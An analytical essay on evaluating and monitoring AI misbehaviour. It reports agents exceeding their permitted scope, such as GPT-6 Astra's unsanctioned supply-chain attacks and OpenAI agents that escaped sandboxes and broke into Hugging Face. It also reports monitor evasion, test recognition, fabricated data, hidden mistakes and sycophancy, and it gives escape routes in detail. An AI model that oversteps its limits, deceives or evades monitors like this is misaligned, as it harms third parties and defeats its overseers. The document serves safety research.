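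According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that Astra often reasoned about what was in scope and then went out of scope anyway. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

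Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval, even in runs where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks. The finding therefore supports having a person answer such requests, or at least refusing them by default, which is fairly easy to do.

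OpenAI, by contrast, found in its own tests that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI was summarising many kinds of test, while UK AISI chose the kind of task that had already produced failures. A model could improve on average and still get worse on those tasks. The average is probably the better guide for a bank that wants help with spreadsheets, but UK AISI's figure is more relevant to anyone about to give Astra a hard hacking task and an internet connection.

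OpenAI also qualified its clean results six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and clarified which evaluations it had built after training. The timing matters because a model may do well on scenarios that resemble its training but not behave well elsewhere.

UK AISI has since taken the same approach to Mythos 5. Its follow-up to the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), includes an evaluation with 100 varied scenarios, which makes it less likely that one odd detail of the original set-up explains the result. The institute acknowledges a gap in this method. A test built from past incidents finds repeats of known failures, and nobody has a good way to look for new ones.

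The damage an unsanctioned attempt could do depends on the model's capability, and Astra is also more capable than its predecessor. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The safeguards were off, there were no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had planned. The agents were doing what they had been asked to do, so the result is not evidence of misalignment, but it does mean that the same rate of unsanctioned attempts would be more dangerous in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

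### When a government tests foreign models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce's successor to the US AI Safety Institute, has published evaluations of Chinese models. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it reported that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

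These figures measure how easily an outsider can get a model to do harmful things, so they are a reason to keep it away from sensitive systems but not evidence of misalignment.

The dispute is over who ran the tests and how the government used them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His department promotes American industry, so it has a reason to choose comparisons that American companies win. CAISI also treats American companies differently. Under a voluntary agreement, OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI disclosed these flaws itself,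 in that post about a successful partnership, whereas Lutnick announced DeepSeek's.

The measurements could still be correct. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the tests. Outsiders can't do this with most of the American models in the comparison. In July 2026 CAISI also worked with another government's institute, UK AISI, to assess Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

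Britain is an American ally, so UK AISI's agreement is only partly independent. But the institute has also published a result that does not help sell American models. It found that the recent Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### Predicting failures from smaller tests

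Single scenarios don't show how to combine several warning signs. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines them into a score with three factors. Misaligned motive covers tendencies such as power-seeking and sycophancy. Harm-enabling capability covers autonomy, hacking, and chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. Monitoring evasion includes deception, sabotage and situational awareness. The researchers divide these factors into 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 tasks.

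They then multiply the three factors:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the three scores assumes that all three factors must be present. A model that scores 0.5 on motive, 0.8 on capability and 0.1 on evasion has an overall score of 0.04, which is low because monitors nearly always catch it. If its evasion score rises to 0.4, its overall score quadruples to 0.16 with no change in its motives.

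To check the score, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 longer simulated cases (20 scenarios with 20 variations each). A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57.

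A correlation of 0.84 is high, but it comes from only 13 models. By the standard calculation, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Even that range assumes the models are independent, and five of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. For a decision about one model in one setting, the relevant correlation is closer to 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates.

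The outcomes the score predicts are also simulated, and the researchers built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of the score's three factors. So the study shows that short tests of separate aspects predict the results of longer tests that combine them. This is useful because short tests need fewer resources, but it doesn't show that either kind of test predicts what happens outside a laboratory. The monitor, GPT-4.1, was an old model by 2026, and a stronger one might catch different models.

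A model that recognises tests and conceals its abilities should score high on evasion, but the same skills can lower its measured scores for motive and capability, and perhaps for evasion itself. Because the overall score is the product of all three, the model most able to deceive its evaluators could appear safe.

The framework is more convincing as a diagnostic tool. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to differences in how well the two models evade monitoring. They also lowered failure rates by directing extra training and monitoring at the weaknesses found in the tests. A developer could use the score to decide what to fix first without relying on it to judge whether a model is safe to release.

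### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, measured it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). During one stretch of o3's training, the share of test transcripts in which the model wrote that it might be in an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly, so a test can make a model look safer than it is.

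Evaluators may find it hard to hide a test from a capable agent. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment with an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Awareness can also make a model look worse. A model that concludes the internet it sees is fake may attack targets it would leave alone if it believed they were real. UK AISI thinks this may explain some of Astra's behaviour, though it still finds the results concerning.

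Suppose, for illustration, that Astra recognised the simulation in half of its runs. If it attacked in 50% of those, it must have attacked in about 8% of the rest to reach 29.2% overall. If it attacked in only 10% of the runs where it recognised the simulation, the figure for the rest would be about 48%. The same overall rate is therefore compatible with very different rates in the runs where the model believed the setting was real, and those runs are the better guide to what it would do in use.

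To separate these cases, evaluators read the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test. This works only if the written reasoning is complete. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often deceived without using any language of deception. UK AISI likewise found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing.

OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where staff had instructed them to try. It has seen no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The finding concerns Astra's abilities rather than its unprompted behavior, but it weakens the evidence from any Astra transcript in which the model appears not to suspect a test.

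### The comparison with talking apes

The broadest criticism of this research comes from Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them from UK AISI itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares the study of AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. The ape researchers reported remarkable conversations, but sceptics who reviewed the recordings found that the animals were often responding to cues from their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research, like the ape research, attributes human traits too readily, depends too much on anecdotes and lacks a clear theory of what it is testing. They want researchers to state hypotheses and use proper control conditions.

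In one of Anthropic's 2025 transcripts, GPT-4.1 was running a fictional city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters about how unfairly its managers were sharing out the water. Nobody had told it to contact the press, but its instructions had stressed its autonomy, and the AI agent running the scenario had put a list of press contacts in its files. Bowman and colleagues call the addition of the list "somewhat gratuitous". A control run without the list would have shown how much of the behaviour was due to it.

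Researchers who build such scenarios can reply that they are not trying to measure frequency. Bowman and colleagues describe their blackmail scenarios as "existence proofs", which show that a model will do something under some conditions. One good example is enough for that. The reply is sound, but a decision about a deployed model depends on how likely the behaviour is in use, which an existence proof does not show.

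Later work also answers some of the criticism. UK AISI's Astra test compared three models on the same tasks and checked whether clearer instructions changed the result. Nobody designed the July runs to draw out deception. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The sequence is still an anecdote from a test with permissive conditions, but a trainer's cues can't explain it the way they perhaps explain the water-supply case.

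### What a bad result can justify

A bad result justifies the strongest response wherever people run the model under the same conditions as the test. For the 2026 results, this means evaluations and internal research, where staff often switch filters off and give agents tools and network access. After July, UK AISI applied this to itself by temporarily cutting off its staff's access to the most capable models. It is now adding finer internet access controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Because these steps slow the institute's work only a little and it could reverse most of them quickly, they would be worth taking even if the true rate of such behaviour were well below the measured one.

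Customers use Astra with its classifiers on, and OpenAI designed those to block this kind of attack. For these customers, the 29.2% is closer to an estimate of what could happen if the safeguards failed. It is a good reason to test the safeguards harder, strictly limit who may switch them off and require a person's approval for risky actions, but it does not by itself justify withdrawing Astra from everyone. The likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation is unknown because nobody has run the test on a model already known to be safe in use.

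The case for withdrawal would be stronger if the behaviour persisted with the safeguards on, occurred in runs where the model showed no sign of suspecting a simulation, or had already happened outside a test. Mythos 5 partly meets the last condition because its targets in July were real, but this was still an evaluation with the filters off.

If the bad result comes from a competitor, the developer should be able to see the transcripts and rerun the scenarios before anyone acts publicly on the result. Bowman and colleagues' trouble with tool commands shows how easily a tester can misread an unfamiliar model's confusion. A government that relies on a test of a foreign model has the same reason to publish its methods. The rerun should include runs with the developer's normal safeguards on, because a decision about customers depends mainly on how often the model misbehaves under those conditions,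 which neither of UK AISI's 2026 tests measured.

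## Monitoring models in use

Once a model is deployed, its developer can count how often it misbehaves on real work with the normal safeguards on. Laboratory tests can only estimate that rate, and the estimate can be too high or too low. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about what they were being tested for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

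Evidence from production is also incomplete. When a filter blocks an action, observers can't see what the model would have done next, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. OpenAI warns that its researchers may use a model differently from other people.

### What developers watch

OpenAI offers automated monitoring to businesses that build agents on its models. According to its *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misinterpreted its instructions where a mistake would matter, such as when deleting things or moving sensitive data. The monitor can stop the conversation. A flag means someone should review what the agent did, but it does not establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

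The monitor runs separately from the agent, so the agent may have deleted files before the conversation stops, and stopping it does not restore them. Coverage also depends on which of OpenAI's two main interfaces a business uses. The system does not cover one of them. On the other, the monitor always runs, but it can stop a conversation only if the customer's software preserves the context in certain ways. The customer receives at most a category of concern, without a transcript, and has no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

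OpenAI monitors its own use more closely. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. The first consists of small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. Whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest, goes to an AI reviewer that reads the conversation, chain of thought and tool use. Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent, which reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person.

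Monitoring that covers almost all traffic can still miss a breach that begins in the unmonitored part. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier version of the monitoring system missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But the July breach began in cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now has a classifier that blocks an action before it happens if a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier also ends the task and alerts a person. For irreversible actions, this is better than catching the problem afterwards, but a false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

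### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a developer monitors one million sessions, of which 10 are bad. The monitor catches 80% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented.

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 1,000 | about 1,008 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 998,990 | about 998,992 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

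Only 8 of the 1,008 flags, or about 0.8%, are correct, even though the monitor is good. It is 800 times as likely to flag a bad session as a harmless one, while a likelihood ratio of 16 was enough to justify restricting a model in the earlier example. Most flags are still false because only 1 session in 100,000 is bad, whereas 1 model in 100 was dangerous in that example.

Even a 0.8% chance that a session is bad can justify stopping it automatically. Under the threshold rule, the developer should do so if stopping a bad session prevents more than about 125 times the harm done by interrupting a harmless one. An agent with access to the only copy of a company's customer records probably meets that condition, while an agent that formats slides does not.

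A flag would arrive about once every thousand sessions, so withdrawing the whole model because of one flag would make no sense. The total number of flags doesn't help much either when misbehaviour is rare. A model with no bad sessions would produce about 1,000 flags, and that number would typically vary by about 30 in either direction by chance, more than the eight flags that real cases add. The total becomes useful when misbehaviour is common. If 1,000 of the million sessions were bad, there would be about 1,800 flags, and the developer would notice the increase.

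For rare failures, a decision about the model has to depend on what people find when they open the flagged sessions. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 252 hours, and a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next real failure.

Adding a second automated reviewer makes this manageable. Suppose it forwards 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms to human reviewers. They then receive about 27 sessions, seven of them real, and need about seven hours to read them. The developer misses roughly one more bad session as a result.

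This calculation assumes that the two reviewers make different mistakes. Anthropic found a case where they might not when it tested new monitors on three earlier incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during evaluations. The monitors that read the chain of thought after the event would have missed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. A second monitor that relied on the same chain of thought would probably make the same mistake, so a check against network logs is more useful than another reading of the transcript.

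Random samples of unflagged sessions are a weak check on rare failures. In the invented example, a 5% sample requires reading 50,000 sessions and has only about a one in ten chance of including at least one of the two missed sessions.

Developers mostly test their monitors on past incidents. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, its new system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself, and no independent validation has been published. In September the system also caught a real case when a model in training reached the internet. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.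 These are good results, but they only concern detection, the 80% in the example. They don't show the false-alarm rate, the 0.1% in the example, which determines how many harmless runs the system would interrupt.

### Failures nobody had listed

A monitor built to detect unauthorised deletions will miss new kinds of problem. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, started from users' reactions instead. AI models searched past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for ones in which the user's mood worsened. They assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this and grouped the cases by theme. OpenAI did not give the models a list of faults to look for.

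In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, without asking or making a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. Some of what the judges found was not misalignment in the sense used here. A wrong answer about an earthquake, based on stale sources, is closer to ordinary error. A polished message asking someone for a gift card looks more like help with a scam, which would be misuse.

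Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood can help reviewers choose which conversations to check, but it is too weak a sign to justify any action by itself.

The judges also rated severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe). Sheahan compared these ratings with human experts' labels and found that GPT-5 was a better judge than the older o3 and o1. GPT-5 also had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real problems that the judge flags. But problem conversations were more common in the test set than in production, so a larger share of the same judge's flags would be false in ordinary use, for the same reason as in the invented example.

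A search that starts from unhappy users can miss flattery, because a user whom the model flatters may stay happy throughout. It can still find some problems that users overlook, since Sheahan reports some that the users had apparently not noticed.

### GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it too flattering. Automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

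The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. On 2 May, the company said that launching the update had been the wrong decision and promised that concerns like the testers' could block future releases even when the metrics were favourable.

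OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and thought this had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that it pleases them too much. The testers' impression was vague, but postponing the update for a week to investigate would have done very little harm, so the launch was an underreaction even on the evidence available at the time. OpenAI responded quickly after launch, partly because the previous version still existed.

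Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In May 2025 it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team.

Late on 7 July, xAI changed the code that feeds its Grok bot, but not the underlying language model. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI turned off its replies on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change. In an apology on 12 July, the company explained that the change had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. The change had also added instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

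Testing the language model alone would therefore not have caught the fault. The episode in May was a warning, because it showed that changing Grok's instructions could transform its posts within hours. Testing the July change on a sample of posts first would have taken little effort, and not doing so was an underreaction. The response took sixteen hours, compared with three days for OpenAI, but Grok's posts were public and the problem was unmistakable.

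The behaviour was common and users complained loudly, so neither company had to search through a thousand false alarms to find a real case. Failures in the logs of AI agents are often much rarer, and there may be nobody reading along to report them.

### What the autumn 2026 reviews counted

In September and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from searches of their agents' records. Most of this material came from training, evaluations and internal use, so the counts don't measure how often the agents fail for customers.

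| Review | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search (July) | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations with possible internet access | 3 incidents, comprising 6 runs |
| Anthropic, wider search (September) | About 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan selected 9.2 million | The same 3 incidents and one more, 7 runs in all; no others as severe |
| OpenAI (September) | Monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.15% contained instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour |
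| OpenAI (September) | Monitored summaries from the training of GPT-6 Astra | 0.27% contained such instructions |

The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Six in 141,000, or about one in 23,500, is more relevant to someone about to run a cybersecurity evaluation with a faulty internet block.

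The first search also missed a set of transcripts in which the model turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident only when it assembled material for METR in August. The wider search then found all four known incidents. This is reassuring, but it is limited evidence that the search missed nothing else, because a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

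OpenAI's percentages concern the summaries an agent writes when its earlier work no longer fits in its context window. The agent then continues from the summary. In one example, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, gives the percentages.

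Astra's rate is about an eighth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but false alarms could affect the comparison. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless summaries, as in the invented example, false alarms would make up about a twentieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's flags and more than a third of Astra's. As models improve, a developer needs a more accurate monitor to measure the improvement.

In mid-September, OpenAI published reports on six subjects, including these summaries. In another of the reports, an unreleased model wrote unrelated instructions into 27 summaries, including one to disregard messages from the developer. A third model found an exposed access key online, used it without permission to look for earnings figures, and made the figures up when it failed to get them. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the company aims to disclose cases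 that reveal new mechanisms or challenge assumptions about safety. Cases selected for that purpose do not show how often the behaviour occurs, as OpenAI cautioned.

Anthropic's October review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered four categories of less serious actions: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

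In one case, Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the police system classified the tip as spam and it never reached the investigators. Anthropic has cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. This is a strong response to cases that did little harm, but it mainly burdens Anthropic's own research, and the company can reverse it.

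OpenAI and Anthropic have no common severity scale. OpenAI labels its highest-priority incidents P0. Under its expanded monitoring, one P0 incident involved agents uploading a spreadsheet to a public file service so that other agents working on it could download it. Anthropic rated three of its incidents on several behaviours, using colours from red to green, and described the ratings as subjective. An outsider can't tell whether a P0 at OpenAI is worse than a red at Anthropic.

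The largest count of incidents comes from an Axios report, which Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) summarises. Unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. The total includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. The count is a good reason to hire more investigators, but nobody can conclude from it that the models are becoming more dangerous without knowing how many sessions the companies searched.

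How often a model appears to misbehave depends on the unit being counted. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. At a rate of 0.01%, a session with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of including at least one circumvention, if they were spread evenly.

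### Misalignment that appears or spreads during deployment

Developers usually judge a model by pre-release tests and assume that its motives will stay much the same in use. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this assumption may soon be wrong. The concern is consistent adversarial misalignment, in which a model works against its developer across most of its instances (running copies).

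An instance of a largely benign model might adopt a harmful long-term goal in a few unusual situations, perhaps when someone gives it a very ambitious real-world task. Tests before release are unlikely to include those situations, so they would probably miss the problem. The instance would have a reason to pass the goal on, because success is more likely if more instances work towards it. It could leave text in shared code that later instances read, or tamper with the instructions and memory files that other instances receive. A sufficiently capable instance might alter the servers that run the model.

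Redwood thinks a model could become misaligned during deployment at a lower level of capability than the more familiar scenario requires, in which a model is misaligned from the start and hides it. That model has to avoid detection through most of its training and testing, while one that becomes misaligned during deployment has nothing to hide until then.

Today's models don't learn from their users, because their weights are fixed and each instance sees only its current input. Redwood replies to this objection that changing the input may be enough, and OpenAI's September reports show that agents already have ways to change it. The 27 summaries carried stray instructions into the next stretch of work, and agents in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board. But as far as OpenAI has described, these agents were not passing on any lasting goal.

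Redwood also cites Grok. Extremist posts influenced what the bot wrote, which shows that unwanted traits can spread through public text. But the case provides no evidence that a model would use this channel strategically, because xAI's own instructions encouraged the influence and the bot made no attempt to hide it.

A developer might argue that no previous model has spread misalignment in this way, so a slightly stronger one probably won't. Redwood considers this reasonable only if the earlier deployments resemble the next one, and points out that the capabilities needed (planning, stealth and hacking) keep improving. The developer might also argue that clumsy early attempts would reveal the problem. Redwood doubts this, because a misaligned model might wait for a good opportunity. Both of Redwood's replies are plausible but hard to test, since they explain why the absence of past attempts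 should not reassure anyone. Redwood thinks the danger is quite unlikely for current models, which are still bad at long-term planning and at avoiding notice.

Of the developers' reports Redwood examined, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos explicitly discusses this kind of spread. Redwood largely agrees with the report's analysis of spread, which relies on the model's weakness at stealthy planning, but objects that the overall risk assessment never refers to that analysis. Meta's report on Muse Spark weighs the evidence on loss of control without mentioning spread. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 system card, xAI's Grok 4.1 model card and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card do not discuss it either, although OpenAI's includes more relevant evidence than the other two, for example on monitoring.

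Outside review of such reports does not necessarily fill the gap. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered part of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, but was based on the report alone. Reviewers need continuing access to records of the model in use to find out whether its behaviour has changed since the tests.

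A judgment about a model would become outdated faster if the model learned continuously from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Users who object to a refusal often have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, without any attack or malice. Frontier models do not yet learn like this on a large scale.

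Redwood's concern already applies, because it doesn't require any change to the weights. Some problems also emerge only when a model does long, real tasks. For example, OpenAI withdrew an internal model in July after it had, among other things, published benchmark results against instructions, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Redwood recommends auditing models continually while they are in use. The Oxford paper proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and automatically re-evaluating it if it exceeds those limits. For models with fixed weights, a developer could apply the same idea to behaviour by repeating the release tests with the instructions, memory files and tools that the model has accumulated in use.

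## Incidents reconstructed afterwards: warnings missed and disclosures delayed

After an AI agent has done damage, investigators can search the logs for moments when somebody could have stopped it. The best-documented case is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI has published its own reconstruction, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an analysis by outside researchers of what the agents did and why.

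Any such reconstruction is biased by hindsight, because it includes the warnings that preceded a disaster but omits similar warnings that were not followed by one. OpenAI's staff had to decide how to respond without knowing which kind of warning they had. OpenAI has not published what it would have lost by responding more strongly at each point, but it is fairly clear what each stronger response would have interrupted.

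### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI's agents often work in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. Many of these had no direct internet access, but agents could download software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. It tried to get out of its sandbox through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet.

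OpenAI later reported that around that time one of its teams noticed an agent using this improvised message board, along with some of the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used Hugging Face users' publicly exposed credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in.

A proportionate response in May would have been to close the route to the internet for the affected runs and tell the security leadership. Some training would have stalled while engineers found another way to supply software packages. Stopping all training would probably have been an overreaction, because the team had seen no harm to anyone and some form of cheating occurs in every current frontier model.

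OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for breaking out of the limits of their tasks, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one run. That run contributed to the internal research model that led the July break-in, so closing the route in May might also have changed what that model learned.

The next warning was the alert of 27 June. The staff on call correctly worked out that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were using the package service as a message board and to reach other systems, but they advised that the run could continue. One likely reason is that these agents were supposed to be hacking something, so an alarm about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working.

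Stopping the run would have wasted some computing time and delayed a measurement, without affecting customers. Suppose repeating the run would have taken a week's work, and a break-in at another company would do a hundred times as much damage as losing that week. Under the threshold rule, stopping was the better choice if the chance of such a break-in was above about 1%. Staff had already seen the agents go beyond the limits of their task, so an estimate below 1% is hard to justify. Their decision not to stop would be easier to defend if they had seen many similar alerts turn out to be harmless, but OpenAI's report does not include the number of such alerts.

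The responders apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before. The agents kept these rights until 4 July, when their activity overloaded the service and caused it to fail. On 5 July staff found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and had a rebuilt version running within about six hours of opening the incident. On 6 July they told JFrog, which makes the software.

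The response was quick and competent as ordinary security work, but it treated the takeover as a software fault. None of the repairs addressed the agents' readiness to look for the next fault. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although one group of colleagues had seen it in May and another in June.

OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Its researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days, according to Wijk and colleagues. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website again, and that evening they had a new message board.

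This restart was the clearest underreaction of the seven weeks. Two days earlier, staff had discovered that agents had taken over a real company system, which was stronger evidence than a suspicious log entry or a result from an artificial scenario. OpenAI could have kept the evaluation off until somebody had explained why the agents did this. That might have taken weeks, but the model responsible for most of the break-in was never meant for release, so delaying its tests would not have delayed a product. A less disruptive option was to restart with a few agents and switch on the chain-of-thought monitors that OpenAI already used for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

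No one at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening, so no one there had a decision to make. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some other internal data. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

OpenAI's oversight did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It also contacted Modal, a cloud provider where the agents had taken over a customer's application.

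On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, and that it could not identify the model they ran on. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

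Few organisations had agents capable of such an attack, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had discovered that its agents had seized one of its own systems. Even a modest suspicion justified searching its network records for unusual traffic to Hugging Face, because the search would have taken little staff time.

OpenAI discovered its role only because the agents went on to attack OpenAI. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other stored secrets and gained control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials.

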